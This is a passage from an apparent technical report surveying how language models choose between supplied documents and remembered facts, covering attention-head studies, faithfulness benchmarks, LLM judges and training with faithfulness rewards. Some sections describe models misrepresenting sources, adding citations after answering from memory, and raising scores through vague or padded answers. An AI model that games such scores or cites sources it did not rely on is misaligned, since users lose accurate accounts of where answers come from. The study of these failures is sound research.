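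To remedy this, they added a special token to those instructions in training, and to every prompt in testing, as a cue to rely on the user's text. This raised the score of a Llama 2 7B model tuned on ShareGPT from 34% to 70% on a version of the hidden-sentence test. Gains on SQuAD were much smaller, between 0.2 and 2.9 points across nine combinations of model and dataset. GPT-4's average rating of the same Llama 2 model's general replies fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10, although ratings rose for six of the nine combinations.

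The hidden sentence didn't contradict anything the models had learned, so this test measures whether a model can find information, not whether it relies on a document over its memory. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*. They tuned two versions of each of three models on about 29,000 examples, one with relevant documents in the examples and one without. In both cases, the loss covered only the response. The table gives each version's average accuracy on eleven sets of questions, with documents supplied during testing, and its accuracy on one of those sets, in which the documents contradicted known facts.

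| | All eleven: tuned without / with documents | Contradicting documents: tuned without / with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9 / 59.2 | 54.1 / 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7 / 61.5 | 60.7 / 72.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.2 / 66.5 | 58.2 / 71.0 |

The benefit was much larger when the documents contradicted the models' memory. On a few of the other sets, the version tuned with documents did worse. When the test supplied no documents, that version was also less accurate on average, much like the models that Uzunoglu and colleagues trained on relevant documents.

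A measure of attention is consistent with these scores. For each token of an answer, Lee and colleagues recorded which part of the input received the most attention. The document did so for 61% of tokens in the version tuned with documents, but for only 24% in the other version, which more often attended to its own reply. They also compared the models' internal vectors with and without a document. On a scale where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction, the average similarity was 0.83 for Llama 3.1 tuned without documents and 0.55 for the version tuned with them. The document therefore had much less effect on the internal vectors of the version tuned without documents.

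Lee and colleagues also trained models on false facts. Models trained without documents memorized the false answers and lost more of their earlier knowledge. Those trained with documents memorized less, presumably because they could copy the answer instead of storing it. Li and colleagues had seen a similar result in 2022, when training on false passages left their models' own knowledge almost unchanged.

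These findings could be consistent with those of Goyal and colleagues, whose models came to rely less on documents even when every training example had one. Lee and colleagues compared two finished models. Reliance on documents could have peaked and then fallen while the first model was being tuned with them, yet still ended higher than in the model tuned without them.

Training heavily on documents may make a model worse at other requests. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) reports that tuning the chat model Vicuna-7B on tasks with supplied texts made it more faithful but lowered its scores for following instructions by 37.9%. Its replies also became shorter, but the scores dropped considerably even among replies of similar length. Lee and colleagues found almost no loss in general ability, with averages of 68.4 and 68.2, but their seven tests mostly measured language comprehension and common-sense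 reasoning. A model can do well on such tests without being good at open-ended requests.

A developer who needs both abilities in a single model could train it on a mix of the two kinds of example, and a roughly even mix gave the best balance. Using two models worked better still, with a simple rule that sent any question with a document attached to the document-trained model. A shoe shop that supplies its returns policy with every question would always use that model.

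### Where the choice happens inside a model

A language model represents each token as a vector and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the vector. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward part of a layer works on one token's vector at a time and is an important source of remembered facts. The last layer's output vector determines the logits for the next token. The document's answer can reach that vector only through attention heads, while a remembered answer can come from the heads or the feed-forward parts.

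In 2024, Jin and colleagues identified a small number of heads in the later layers that had a strong influence on this choice. "Context heads" promote the answer in the prompt, and "memory heads" promote the one stored in the weights. Removing heads of one kind shifted the model's answers toward the other source without any retraining. Later work found that many of the most influential heads do both jobs at once. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, therefore give each head a score,

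*S* = (*c* − *m*) / (|*c*| + |*m*|),

where *c* is how much the head favors the prompt's answer and *m* how much it favors the remembered one. A head that contributes 3 to the former and 1 to the latter scores 0.5. A pure context head scores 1 and a pure memory head −1.

Jeripity Venkata describes two ways, identified by other researchers, in which this process can produce an unfaithful answer. Attention heads that should copy from the document can fail to keep doing so as the answer proceeds, or the feed-forward layers can add so much remembered information that it overwrites what the heads copied. The two problems need different remedies, because strengthening the document's signal might not be enough if the feed-forward layers overwrite it.

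Switching off an attention head is a better test of whether it causes a model to follow a document than observing that it is active when the model does so. This can be done, for example, by replacing the head's output with its average over many prompts. If the answers change, and switching off random heads changes nothing, the head probably matters.

### Rewired or gated

Pandere and colleagues used this method to test whether instruction tuning makes a model rely on different heads, which they call rewiring, or changes how strongly the same heads act, which they call gating. They compared three small base models with the tuned versions their developers released, using several hundred false statements about athletes, companies, languages and capitals.

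In one form of the test, the prompt gave a false sentence and then repeated it without its last word: "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of". In the other, a short passage stated the false claim several times with supporting details, such as that Messi had joined the NBA, and was followed by a question and the beginning of an answer. These are the percentages of prompts on which the models repeated the false answer from the text.

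| | One sentence: base / tuned | Coherent passage: base / tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5 / 26.3 | 98.3 / 95.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5 / 22.0 | 100.0 / 87.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0 / 36.9 | 99.7 / 99.2 |

When the supplied text was one sentence long, the base models usually followed it and the tuned models usually didn't. This is the opposite of the result expected if base models relied on memory and instruction tuning taught them to use documents. Tuned models were also somewhat more likely to give neither the text's answer nor the remembered one. Gemma did this on none of the 870 prompts before tuning and on 48 after, far too few to explain the 50-point drop in how often it followed the text.

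The difference almost disappeared with a coherent passage. Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning makes models skeptical of unsupported claims, but that well-written falsehoods still persuade them. They note that this skepticism helps against a false sentence planted in a document, but could also make a model reject a true update if the document states it briefly.

The experiment doesn't establish that the models followed the passages because of the evidence in them. The passages also repeated the false answer several times and ended in a question, and Sun, Bai and Dredze had found that repetition alone makes models rely on a text more. In the one-sentence test, the prompt breaks off in the middle of an exact repetition, which a base model might complete without treating the first sentence as a source. Wording could also explain much of the disagreement with Kim and colleagues, who found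 that tuning had the opposite effect in Pythia. Fouilhé and colleagues showed that a question's wording can strongly affect a model's use of memory.

Tuning changed how strongly attention heads acted much more than it changed which heads mattered. Of the ten heads that mattered most for the choice between text and memory, eight or nine were usually the same before and after tuning. Only two or three heads in each model switched between favoring the text and favoring memory. The connections between components changed more, especially in Qwen, but not enough for Pandere and colleagues to call it rewiring.

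They then switched off either the five strongest context heads or the five strongest memory heads. The table shows the resulting change, in percentage points, in the share of one-sentence prompts on which the model followed the text.

| | Context heads off: base / tuned | Memory heads off: base / tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −31 / −10 | +8 / +4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −41 / −12 | +20 / +15 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −83 / −34 | +10 / +25 |

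Switching off five specific heads, out of hundreds, reduced how often base Gemma followed the text from 87% to about 4%. Switching off five random heads from the same half of the network had almost no effect on average, so those specific heads were responsible for nearly all of the model's tendency to follow the text. The effects were smaller in the tuned models, partly because they rarely followed the text to begin with.

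The memory heads account for less of the change from tuning. In tuned Gemma, switching them off raised the share of prompts on which the model followed the text from 37% to about 62%, only halfway back to the base model's 87%. In Llama, switching them off recovered 4 of the 41 percentage points lost in tuning. The rest must come from elsewhere, perhaps from weaker context heads or the feed-forward layers.

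*Rewired or Gated?* is a preprint about models with 3 to 4 billion weights, and its results shouldn't be applied to much larger models without further tests. All the statements were false, all the answers were single tokens, and most statements concerned which sport an athlete plays. The tuned models received plain text without their usual chat template, so the chat template, which hurt retrieval in the study by Wang and colleagues, cannot explain why they rejected the false statements. Using the template might have changed the result in either direction.

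In Jeripity Venkata's test, by contrast, two newer commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, almost always followed a bare false sentence, even about a famous subject. That test asked a direct question, and nobody outside the companies can compare these models with their base versions. Still, instruction tuning clearly does not always produce the skepticism that Pandere and colleagues found.

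Adjusting a model's internal vectors can also change the balance, without switching any heads off. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, gave four tuned models the same questions with and without a contradicting passage, and calculated the average difference between each model's vectors at one layer under the two conditions. Adding a multiple of this difference to the vector at that layer moved answers toward memory, and subtracting it moved them toward the passage. On passages with swapped names, Qwen3 8B gave the passage's answer 36.7% of the time normally and 56.0% with the difference subtracted. Gemma 2 9B gave the remembered answer 32.8% of the time normally and 80.9% with the difference added. The same adjustment improved results on tasks that involve retrieved documents, long conversations and written rules, so it may affect the use of supplied information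 more generally.

### How inventions can fall while reliance on memory rises

InstructGPT invented content about half as often as GPT-3 on closed-domain prompts. This result is compatible with a tuned model rejecting a document more often, because it mostly reflects additions to a source, while the conflict tests measure which of two competing answers a model gives.

Suppose the shoe shop supplies its policy to a base model and asks how long customers have to return their shoes. The model might write "21 days" and then add three more customer questions with made-up answers. A labeler would mark the reply as containing invented content, but a conflict test would count it as a success, particularly if the test scores at most ten tokens of the reply, as the one by Pandere and colleagues does. A tuned model might write only "30 days", which avoids the invented questions but fails the conflict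 test.

A labeler would also mark down the "30 days". But people rarely send a model documents that contradict well-known facts, so a model could get much worse at handling such conflicts without much effect on its overall rate of invented content. A model that always followed a contradicting document could still invent a requirement, such as keeping the shoebox.

The studies also cover different stages of training. Goyal and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues (for their remedy) trained models on written responses, while InstructGPT also learned from people's rankings. Pandere and colleagues tested released models that had been through whatever training their developers chose, so comparing the first and last versions can't show which stage made them more skeptical.

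The right test depends on how the model will be used. A shop with an ordinary policy will probably see more unsupported additions than conflicts between the document and the model's memory, and a conflict test would miss those additions. For a hospital whose new guideline reverses long-standing advice, it matters more whether the model follows the document or its memory, so a low average rate of invented content would be little reassurance.

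## How the faithfulness of long answers is measured, 2020 to 2026

A program can grade a conflict test just by checking a short answer for one of two names. But people who give a model a document often want a paragraph or more, and any claim in that paragraph might lack support. Trained people can check a long answer against its source, but they are slow. Most large tests therefore use language models as judges, although these judges miss many unsupported claims and reject many answers that people accept.

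### Why matching a reference answer fails

SQuAD's scores compare an answer with a reference that a person chose. For longer answers, this can reward the wrong one. Suppose the reference for a question about the shoe shop's returns is "You have 21 days and will get store credit." Two possible answers would get these F1 scores, ignoring "the" as usual:

| Answer | Words shared with the reference | F1 | Faithful to the policy |
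|---|---|---|---|
| "You have 30 days and will get store credit." | 8 of 9 | 0.89 | No |
| "Send the shoes back unworn within 21 days for store credit." | 4 of 10 | 0.42 | Yes |

The first answer gets the returns period wrong, but that is only one word in nine. The second loses marks for its wording and for adding a detail that the policy supports. The problem is worse for longer answers, because a good paragraph can be phrased in more ways and one wrong number affects its score less.

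The references are often unfaithful too. Rashkin and colleagues had people check 200 examples from each of several datasets. In CNN/DM, the references are highlights published with news articles, and the article fully supported only 54.1% of those that the raters could understand. In Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of conversations where one speaker draws on Wikipedia, the figure was 15.6%. A single unsupported detail was enough to fail a reference, and the raters compared each Wizard of Wikipedia reply with only one sentence, so replies that included ordinary chat probably failed often. Still, a model that reproduced those replies exactly would get a perfect score for matching the references while being unfaithful to its source more than 80% of the time. A model trained to stay close to the supplied sentence passed the same check 92.4% of the time.

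### People as judges

Rashkin and colleagues applied the "According to the source" test to whole answers in two steps. A rater first reads the answer and any earlier conversation, without the source, and decides whether the whole answer is understandable. The rater then sees the source and decides whether it supports everything in the answer. Hiding the source at first made raters stricter about unclear answers, probably because they could not use it to work out what the answer meant.

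Raters need the earlier conversation because a reply such as "He was 25 years old" leaves out who was 25 and when. They have to read it as "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* was released" and check that statement. Five raters judged each answer, and the majority decided. Summaries copied from the article passed 99.4% of the time, compared with 87.2% for those from a model that wrote its own sentences.

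Checking claims by hand is too slow for testing every new model. In *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), two postgraduate students needed about ten hours to check just over 120 claims about research papers, because they had to understand the papers first.

### Questions and entailment

An early way to automate the check was to turn an answer's claims into questions. In *FEQA*, a 2020 measure for summaries, a program hides a phrase in the summary and writes a question whose answer is that phrase. A reading system then answers the question from the source. If its answer differs from the hidden phrase, the claim is probably unsupported. For the claim that customers have 30 days to return shoes, the question would be how long they have, and the reading system would find "21 days" in the policy instead of "30 days".

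The check is only as reliable as the reading system. If a model invents the claim that the shop pays the return postage, a span selector that cannot abstain might also answer "The shop", and the claim would pass.

An entailment model directly classifies whether the source supports a claim, contradicts it, or does neither. Researchers also use entailment models to score citations. Citation precision is the share of an answer's citations that support the statements they are attached to, and citation recall is the share of its statements that have a supporting citation. If an answer makes four statements, gives one citation each for three of them, and two of those citations support their statements, its precision is 2/3 and its recall is 2/4.

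Specialized classifiers tend to accept only short texts or to reason poorly, as Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*. A developer can split a long document and test a claim against each piece, but some claims depend on more than one piece. If George Harrison's date of birth is in one piece and an album's release date is in another, neither piece alone supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out. General-purpose language models can read the whole document, which is largely why they have become the usual judges.

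### Scoring one claim at a time

A long answer is rarely all right or all wrong. Many tests therefore split it into single claims, check each one, and compute

score = number of supported claims / number of claims.

Suppose the shoe shop's model writes, "You can return the shoes within 21 days of delivery. They must be unworn. The shop will refund you in store credit. It also needs the original box." The policy supports the first three claims but not the fourth, so the answer scores 0.75, though it is unfaithful under the strict definition.

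Scoring by the average share of faithful claims can rank models differently from scoring by the share of fully faithful answers. A model that adds one invented claim to three faithful ones in every answer averages 0.75, but none of its answers is fully faithful. Another model that gives 75 perfect answers and 25 completely invented ones also averages 0.75, but three quarters of its answers are fully faithful. The second model would suit a shop that can send doubtful cases to its staff, while the first would give every customer an invented claim.

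A model can also raise its score by claiming less. "The shop accepts some returns" contains one claim, which the policy supports, so it scores 1/1. An empty answer has no claims, so the formula gives 0/0. It passes under the strict definition because it contains no unsupported claims, so a program that follows that definition would give it 1. Padding can raise the score too. If the four-claim answer also repeated six more details that the policy supports, it would score 9/10 even though it still included the invented box.

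The usual remedy is to measure recall as well, which is the share of the required content that the answer includes. If a good reply must mention the 21 days, the condition of the shoes and the store credit, "The shop accepts some returns" has a recall of zero. Fan and colleagues instead check up to five randomly chosen claims per response. This stops long responses from dominating the total, but a vague response would still get a perfect score if its few claims were sound.

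Splitting an answer into claims can introduce errors. Each claim has to make sense alone, so "They must be unworn" has to become "Shoes returned to this shop must be unworn." Checking claims separately can also miss errors that arise only when sentences are combined. Two sentences from a news article may each be accurate, but putting them in the wrong order can misrepresent the sequence of events or make "he" refer to the wrong man. For this reason, Rashkin and colleagues had their raters judge each summary as a whole.

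### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding is probably the best-documented test of long answers from a supplied document. Google researchers launched it with a public leaderboard. Jacovi and colleagues hired people to write 1,719 requests, each about a document from the web. They published 860 of these and kept 859 private to protect the test. The documents average 2,500 tokens, run to at most 32,000, and cover fields such as medicine, law, finance and retail.

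In one example, the document is a study of pregnancies in women over 40, and the user wants a summary of the three kinds of complications it covered. Other requests are for information or a rewritten document, so the test is broader than summary-only leaderboards such as Vectara's. Every prompt includes an instruction to use only the document. Jacovi and colleagues left out requests that needed expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning, so the test is easier than much professional work.

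Each response must pass two checks. The first is whether it meets the request. If a user supplies a company's report and asks why revenue fell in the third quarter, a model might reply that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The report supports that reply, but the reply is disqualified because it doesn't explain the fall. The second check is whether the document supports every claim that needs support. A single unsupported claim fails the whole response, so the four-claim answer about shoes would score 0 here, not 0.75.

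At launch, the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model's score was the average of the three judges' pass rates, so a response that two judges rated fully supported earned two thirds of a point. A response was disqualified only if all three judged that it didn't meet the request. Disqualifying responses lowered scores by between 1% and 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

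In a test of that first check on 450 responses that people had labeled, Claude appears to have caught 37% of the inadequate ones, Gemini 26% and GPT-4o 19%. The paper doesn't state which label its miss rates refer to, but under the opposite reading the judges would have rejected most of the good responses. Since a response was rejected only if all three judges agreed, together they could have caught at most 19% of the inadequate ones, so many vague responses can still receive full marks.

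In version 2, Cheng and colleagues kept the requests and documents but replaced the three judges with two newer ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. They also slightly changed the prompt for judging support. The table gives each version's five highest scores and its lowest score, in percent.

| Version 1, at launch | Score | Version 2, December 2025 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 83.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 |
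| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 82.9 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.0 | GPT-5 | 69.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79.4 | Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 |
| GPT-4o | 78.8 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 |
| o1-preview (last of 9) | 61.7 | o4-mini (last of 15) | 29.3 |

The margins of error are about two points for most models and about three for Opus 4.5 and o4-mini, so the three models between 69% and 70% are effectively tied. Version 2 also uses different, much stricter judges, so its lower scores are not evidence that models became less faithful during 2025.

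Fan and colleagues object that tests of this kind also measure instruction following, because a model has to restrict itself to the document when told to. The objection is fair if the aim is to measure a general tendency to make things up. But a hospital or a shop that wants answers from its own documents needs the model to follow that instruction, so for their purposes the test should measure that too.

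### How often the judges are wrong

To choose the new judges, Cheng and colleagues compared several models' judgments with human labels on 320 responses, 252 labelled as fully supported and 68 as not fully supported. The counts below are calculated from the rates reported in the paper.

| Judge | Unsupported responses caught, of 68 | Supported responses wrongly rejected, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, old prompt | 10 | 3 |
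| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, old prompt | 19 | 54 |
| GPT-4o, old prompt | 20 | 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new prompt | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5, new prompt | 46 | 69 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted nearly every response. GPT-5 caught far more of the unsupported ones, but people had accepted 69 of the 115 responses it rejected. A judge that passed every response would have agreed with people 79% of the time, more often than either of the new judges, but it would have caught no unsupported responses. Cheng and colleagues therefore chose the judges by macro-F1, which averages a judge's F1 on supported responses with its F1 on unsupported ones. Both new judges scored about 65 out of 100, against 44 for a judge that passed everything.

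These errors make it hard to interpret a score as the share of answers that are faithful. Together, the new judges would have rated 70% of the labeled responses as fully supported, while human raters judged 79% to be. The error rates in the table are not enough to correct the scores. At those rates, the two judges would pass 42% of a model's responses even if every one contained an unsupported claim, yet o3 scored 36.2% and o4-mini 29.3%. Disqualified responses may explain some of that gap, but the judges' error rates probably also vary from one model to another, perhaps because some models make more obvious mistakes.

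Jacovi and colleagues also found that the judge models in the first version rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average than those of other models, which is one reason they used judges from three companies. Version 2 has judges from Google and OpenAI but none from Anthropic or xAI, whose models are also on the leaderboard, so a lead of a point or two between different companies' models may mean very little.

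A judge's own knowledge could also cause errors. The judge is a language model, so like the model it grades, it can draw on what it learned in training instead of the document. If a response adds that customers usually pay for return postage, the judge might accept the claim because it matches what the judge learned in training, even though it isn't in the policy. If a document contains a false claim and the response repeats it faithfully, the judge might mark the response down. One of the version 1 judge prompts includes an instruction meant to prevent this: "You should not employ world knowledge unless it is truly trivial."

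The agreement figures don't show how well that works, because they don't separate errors of this kind from ordinary misreading. A better test would give judges documents with altered facts and check whether they still accept answers that follow the alterations. Human judges can make these errors too, and Menick and colleagues even told theirs to mark down answers they knew to be false.

### Right answer, wrong page

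A citation helps a reader check an answer only if it points to the right place. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CiteVQA*, tested whether models' citations do this, using 1,897 questions about 711 PDF files averaging 41 pages. Models received the pages as images. For each statement in the answer, they had to give the page and the coordinates of a box around the evidence.

An answer counts only if both its content and its citations pass. The content passes if a judge model gives it at least 4 out of 5 for correctness. The citations pass if the judge gives them at least 4 out of 5 for how well they support the answer, or if the cited boxes match at least 60% of the essential evidence. Ma and colleagues identified that evidence by hiding one paragraph, table or image at a time and checking whether a strong model could still answer the question.

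| | Average answer score, out of 100 | Right answer with the right evidence, % |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 84.5 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 |

GPT-5.4 had the best answers of the 20 models but came third when the evidence also had to be correct. Qwen3.6-Plus answered almost as well but usually failed to show where its answer came from. Qwen3-VL-235B did best among the models with public weights, though it may have benefited from also being the main judge. In one case it answered correctly but cited areas of the page that were blank or contained only part of the evidence.

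GPT-5.4's 87.1 is an average mark and its 59.0 is a pass rate, so the drop doesn't mean that it cited the wrong evidence for 28% of the questions. If half of a model's answers got 5 out of 5 and the other half got 3, its average would be 80 out of 100, but only 50% of its answers could pass, however good the citations. A later paper, *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026), uses a clearer measure, the share of correct answers that fail to cite appropriate evidence. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and cites appropriate evidence for 60 of those, this rate is 20/80, or 25%.

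Ma and colleagues sorted the failures by cause. Between 35% and 52% came from citing the wrong page or the wrong item on it, and only 1% to 5% came from a box drawn slightly off. The rest were mostly wrong answers. Citing the wrong place is a serious problem for someone who has to check a figure in a long contract, but it doesn't show that the model answered from memory. The model may have read the right paragraph and then been unable to report where it was.

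### Sources that exist but don't support the claim

When a model searches the web, a source it cites may not exist or may not contain what the model claims. Fan and colleagues measure these two failures separately with HalluHard, a benchmark of 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model then asks two follow-up questions. The tested model has to cite sources for its factual claims, except in programming. It either searches the web or cites sources from memory, so HalluHard does not test answers from a supplied document.

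In one example, a model cited a real paper on the SimpleQA benchmark, with the correct details, but described the questions as covering time-sensitive knowledge. The paper in fact requires answers that don't change over time. Someone who only checked that the paper existed would have missed the mistake. These are the percentages of claims that failed each check on the research questions:

| | Source missing or misidentified | Source does not support the claim |
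|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 28.1 | 73.8 |
| The same, with web search | 6.4 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 83.9 |
| The same, with web search | 7.0 | 29.5 |

Web search mostly fixed the first problem. It also reduced the second, but GPT-5.2 still misrepresented its sources in about half of its claims. This may be partly because many papers are PDFs, which the models could not open from search results. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers than Claude, which relied more on encyclopedias. A model with the full paper in its input might do considerably better, so these rates are a poor guide to answers from supplied text.

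The judge also needs access to the full source. An earlier checker called SAFE searches Google for each claim but reads only the snippets on the results page. Its verdicts on whether a source supported a claim matched human labels 81.8% of the time. Fan and colleagues' judge opens the pages and PDFs and reads up to about 1,500 of the most relevant words, and its verdicts matched the labels 87.9% of the time. The two students who labeled the claims agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. All three figures come from only ten responses, and a judge that reads 1,500 words can still miss a sentence elsewhere in a long paper.

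### Citations added after the answer

As with GopherCite's quotations, a model could answer from memory and then cite a document that agrees. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also helped cause the model to write it. In this report, faithfulness requires only support.

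Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalization in Command R+, a Cohere model with 104 billion weights, trained to answer from retrieved passages. In its standard procedure, the model picks the relevant passages and those to cite, then writes a plain answer, and finally writes a version with citations. The researchers gave it questions from Natural Questions with five Wikipedia passages each. From each answer, they took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added only that phrase to a different passage, and asked the question again. The altered passage still contained no statement about penguins, so the model had no reason to cite it.

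When the phrase appeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered passage for it in 12% of cases if the passage was a random one, 57% if the model had previously judged the passage relevant without citing it, and 55% if it had cited the passage for something else. Evidently, the model chose its citations by matching words at least some of the time.

Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57% of citations were post-rationalized, but the experiment doesn't quite show that. The passages that originally supported the phrase were usually still in the input, so the model could have taken "Emperor penguin" from one of them and then cited every passage containing those words. In that case, the citations would be careless, but the answer would still have come from the documents. They acknowledge as limitations that they tested only one model and did not examine what happened inside it.

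An older result shows more directly how often a model can give supported answers from memory, without seeing the source. Rashkin and colleagues included a version of T5 that received a question and the earlier conversation but not the document. Among the answers that raters could understand, the document fully supported 22% to 25%, depending on the model's size, compared with about 87% when the model received the document. The supported answers would count as faithful even though the model produced them without the document. Chen and colleagues had found a similarly low share for GPT-3.5 without documents. Both models are old, and newer ones that remember more would probably produce supported text without a document more often.

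The same uncertainty affects any test where the text and the model's memory agree. Ma and colleagues removed questions that one model could answer without the document, but other models may be able to answer some of the remaining questions from memory. The documents in FACTS Grounding came from the web and may have been in the models' training data. Jacovi and colleagues reply that the requests are new, that every leading model has trained on web text, and that answering new questions about familiar documents is a normal use. These points are reasonable for a leaderboard, and it is hard to produce a long answer from memory in which every claim matches a particular document. But a high-scoring answer could still include details that the model remembered, and the score doesn't show what the model would do with a document that contradicted what it remembered.

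Testing whether a model relied on a document requires changing the document, as *ClashEval* and *FaithEval* do for short answers. Wallat and colleagues propose the same principle for citations. If someone alters the relevant information in a cited document, the model should change its statement or stop relying on that document for it. Suppose a shoe shop allows 30 days for returns, like most shops, and its model answers "30 days" with a citation to the policy. The citation is correct whether the model read the number in the policy or remembered it. If the shop changes the policy to 14 days and the model still gives the same answer and citation, it was probably not relying on the policy.

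## Training on faithfulness rewards and the effect of reasoning training, 2024 to 2026

Altering a document can show whether a model relies on it, and since 2024 researchers have also trained models on altered documents, rewarding them for relying on the text. This training makes small models much more likely to follow a document that contradicts their memory. It helps less with long answers, and models are unlikely to learn to abstain unless training rewards that too. Reasoning training, which mainly rewards correct final answers, has had mixed effects. Two reasoning models answered short questions about a document better than their non-reasoning counterparts, but one of them and several other reasoning models did badly on tests of summary faithfulness.

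### Preferring the passage's answer

Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, trained models on pairs of answers to the same question, one based on an altered passage and the other on real-world facts. They started with about 30,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database. GPT-4 wrote passages containing these facts, and a program replaced the relevant names, including their aliases and related words. The resulting test, ConFiQA, has three sets of 6,000 questions. The first set asks about a single altered fact. Questions in the other two require a chain of two to four facts; one set alters one fact in the chain, and the other alters all of them.

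One question asks for the head of state of the country where the English footballer Bobby Moore holds citizenship. In the supplied text, Moore is American and the president of the United States is Željko Komšić, who is actually a Bosnian politician. The preferred answer works through these two claims to reach Komšić, while the rejected answer works through the real facts to reach Charles III.

The training method is direct preference optimization, or DPO. It uses people's or a program's preferences directly, without the separate reward model that InstructGPT needed. Let *x* be the passage and question, *f* the answer from the passage and *m* the answer from memory. With π for the probabilities of the model in training and π<sub>0</sub> for those of the original model, the loss for one pair is

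L = −log σ(β log[π(*f* | *x*) / π<sub>0</sub>(*f* | *x*)] − β log[π(*m* | *x*) / π<sub>0</sub>(*m* | *x*)]),

where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)). The loss falls when the passage's answer gains probability relative to the remembered one, compared with where each started. The constant β controls how far the model moves from the original.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the two answers to a question about the shoe shop's policy are "21 days" and "30 days". The loss starts at 0.69. If training makes "21 days" ten times as probable and "30 days" a tenth as probable, the loss falls to 0.49. It would fall by the same amount if "21 days" stayed the same and "30 days" became a hundredth as probable. The method could therefore teach a model to avoid the remembered answer without teaching it to give the one in the passage. On ConFiQA's single-fact questions, answers matching neither source also became rarer in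 all four models below, so this didn't happen there.

The table shows the percentage of the time each model gave the passage's answer. The prompting column shows results for prompts that combine Zhou and colleagues' question about a narrator's opinion with an instruction to follow the passage.

| | Untuned | Prompting only | Trained on the passage's answers only | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
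| Llama 2 7B | 61.5 | 77.3 | 63.2 | 92.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8 | 32.7 | 36.9 | 69.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3 | 60.3 | 39.4 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0 | 58.0 | 24.8 | 74.3 |

Training on the passage's answers alone (third column) had almost no effect, and Bi and colleagues conclude that a model has to compare good and bad answers to learn to follow passages in general. The result is odd, because Li and colleagues and Neeman and colleagues got large gains in 2022 from ordinary training on altered passages, and a later study got a moderate gain from it on ConFiQA. The particular training data or settings probably explain part of the failure.

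Context-DPO's training and test passages came from the same process, so results on other data are more informative. On Natural Questions passages with swapped answers, Context-DPO raised how often the four models gave the substituted answer from 51–61% to 89–98%. Prompting alone raised it to 78–87%, so a developer who only needs to handle simple swaps could get much of the benefit without training.

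Bi and colleagues also report that newer and larger models did worse on ConFiQA. GPT-4o gave the passage's answer to only 12.1% of the single-fact questions. But *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that 52.2% of GPT-4o's replies to this set contained the passage's answer. The first study used a stricter rule, excluding replies that also mentioned the original answer, but this can't explain the whole gap. The share of replies that exactly matched the passage's answer also differed, at 0.0% in the first study and 43.3% in the second, so the prompts or the testing procedure must have differed substantially. A low ConFiQA score is therefore weak evidence that a model generally sticks to its own answers over the supplied text, especially since GPT-4o readily followed false documents in other tests.

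*ParamMute* (2025) instead reduces the activity of the layers that supply remembered facts. Like context-aware decoding, this addresses the choice between the document and memory. There is no obvious reason it would teach a model what to do when the document has no answer.

### Rewards that a program can check

A program can easily check whether a model's answer is "21 days", but not whether the source text supports every claim in a paragraph. Si and colleagues tried to address this problem with CANOE, which uses short-answer questions to train models to write faithful long answers.

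The researchers took facts from Wikidata and had GPT-4o write a passage and a question for each. The answer was already part of the fact, so nobody had to label the data. The 10,000 training questions were of four kinds. In the first, the passage stated the answer directly. In the second, the model had to combine up to four facts. The third joined up to three unrelated passages, and the fourth used a passage containing a false fact, with the false answer marked as correct.

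For each question, the model wrote out its reasoning, then a long answer in full sentences, then a short one of a few words. It could earn three points:

- One for accuracy, if the short answer exactly matched the known answer.
- One for the long answer, if the model could still find the known answer when the long answer replaced the passage.
- One for format, if the response had all its parts in the right form.

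The model wrote several responses to each question, and training compared them with each other. In the usual form of this method, a response with reward *r<sub>i</sub>* has an advantage of

*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable. Here are four invented responses to a question about the shoe shop's returns period, all in the right format:

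| Long answer | Short answer | Accuracy | Long answer's point | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Customers have 21 days from delivery." | 21 days | 1 | 1 | 3 | +0.90 |
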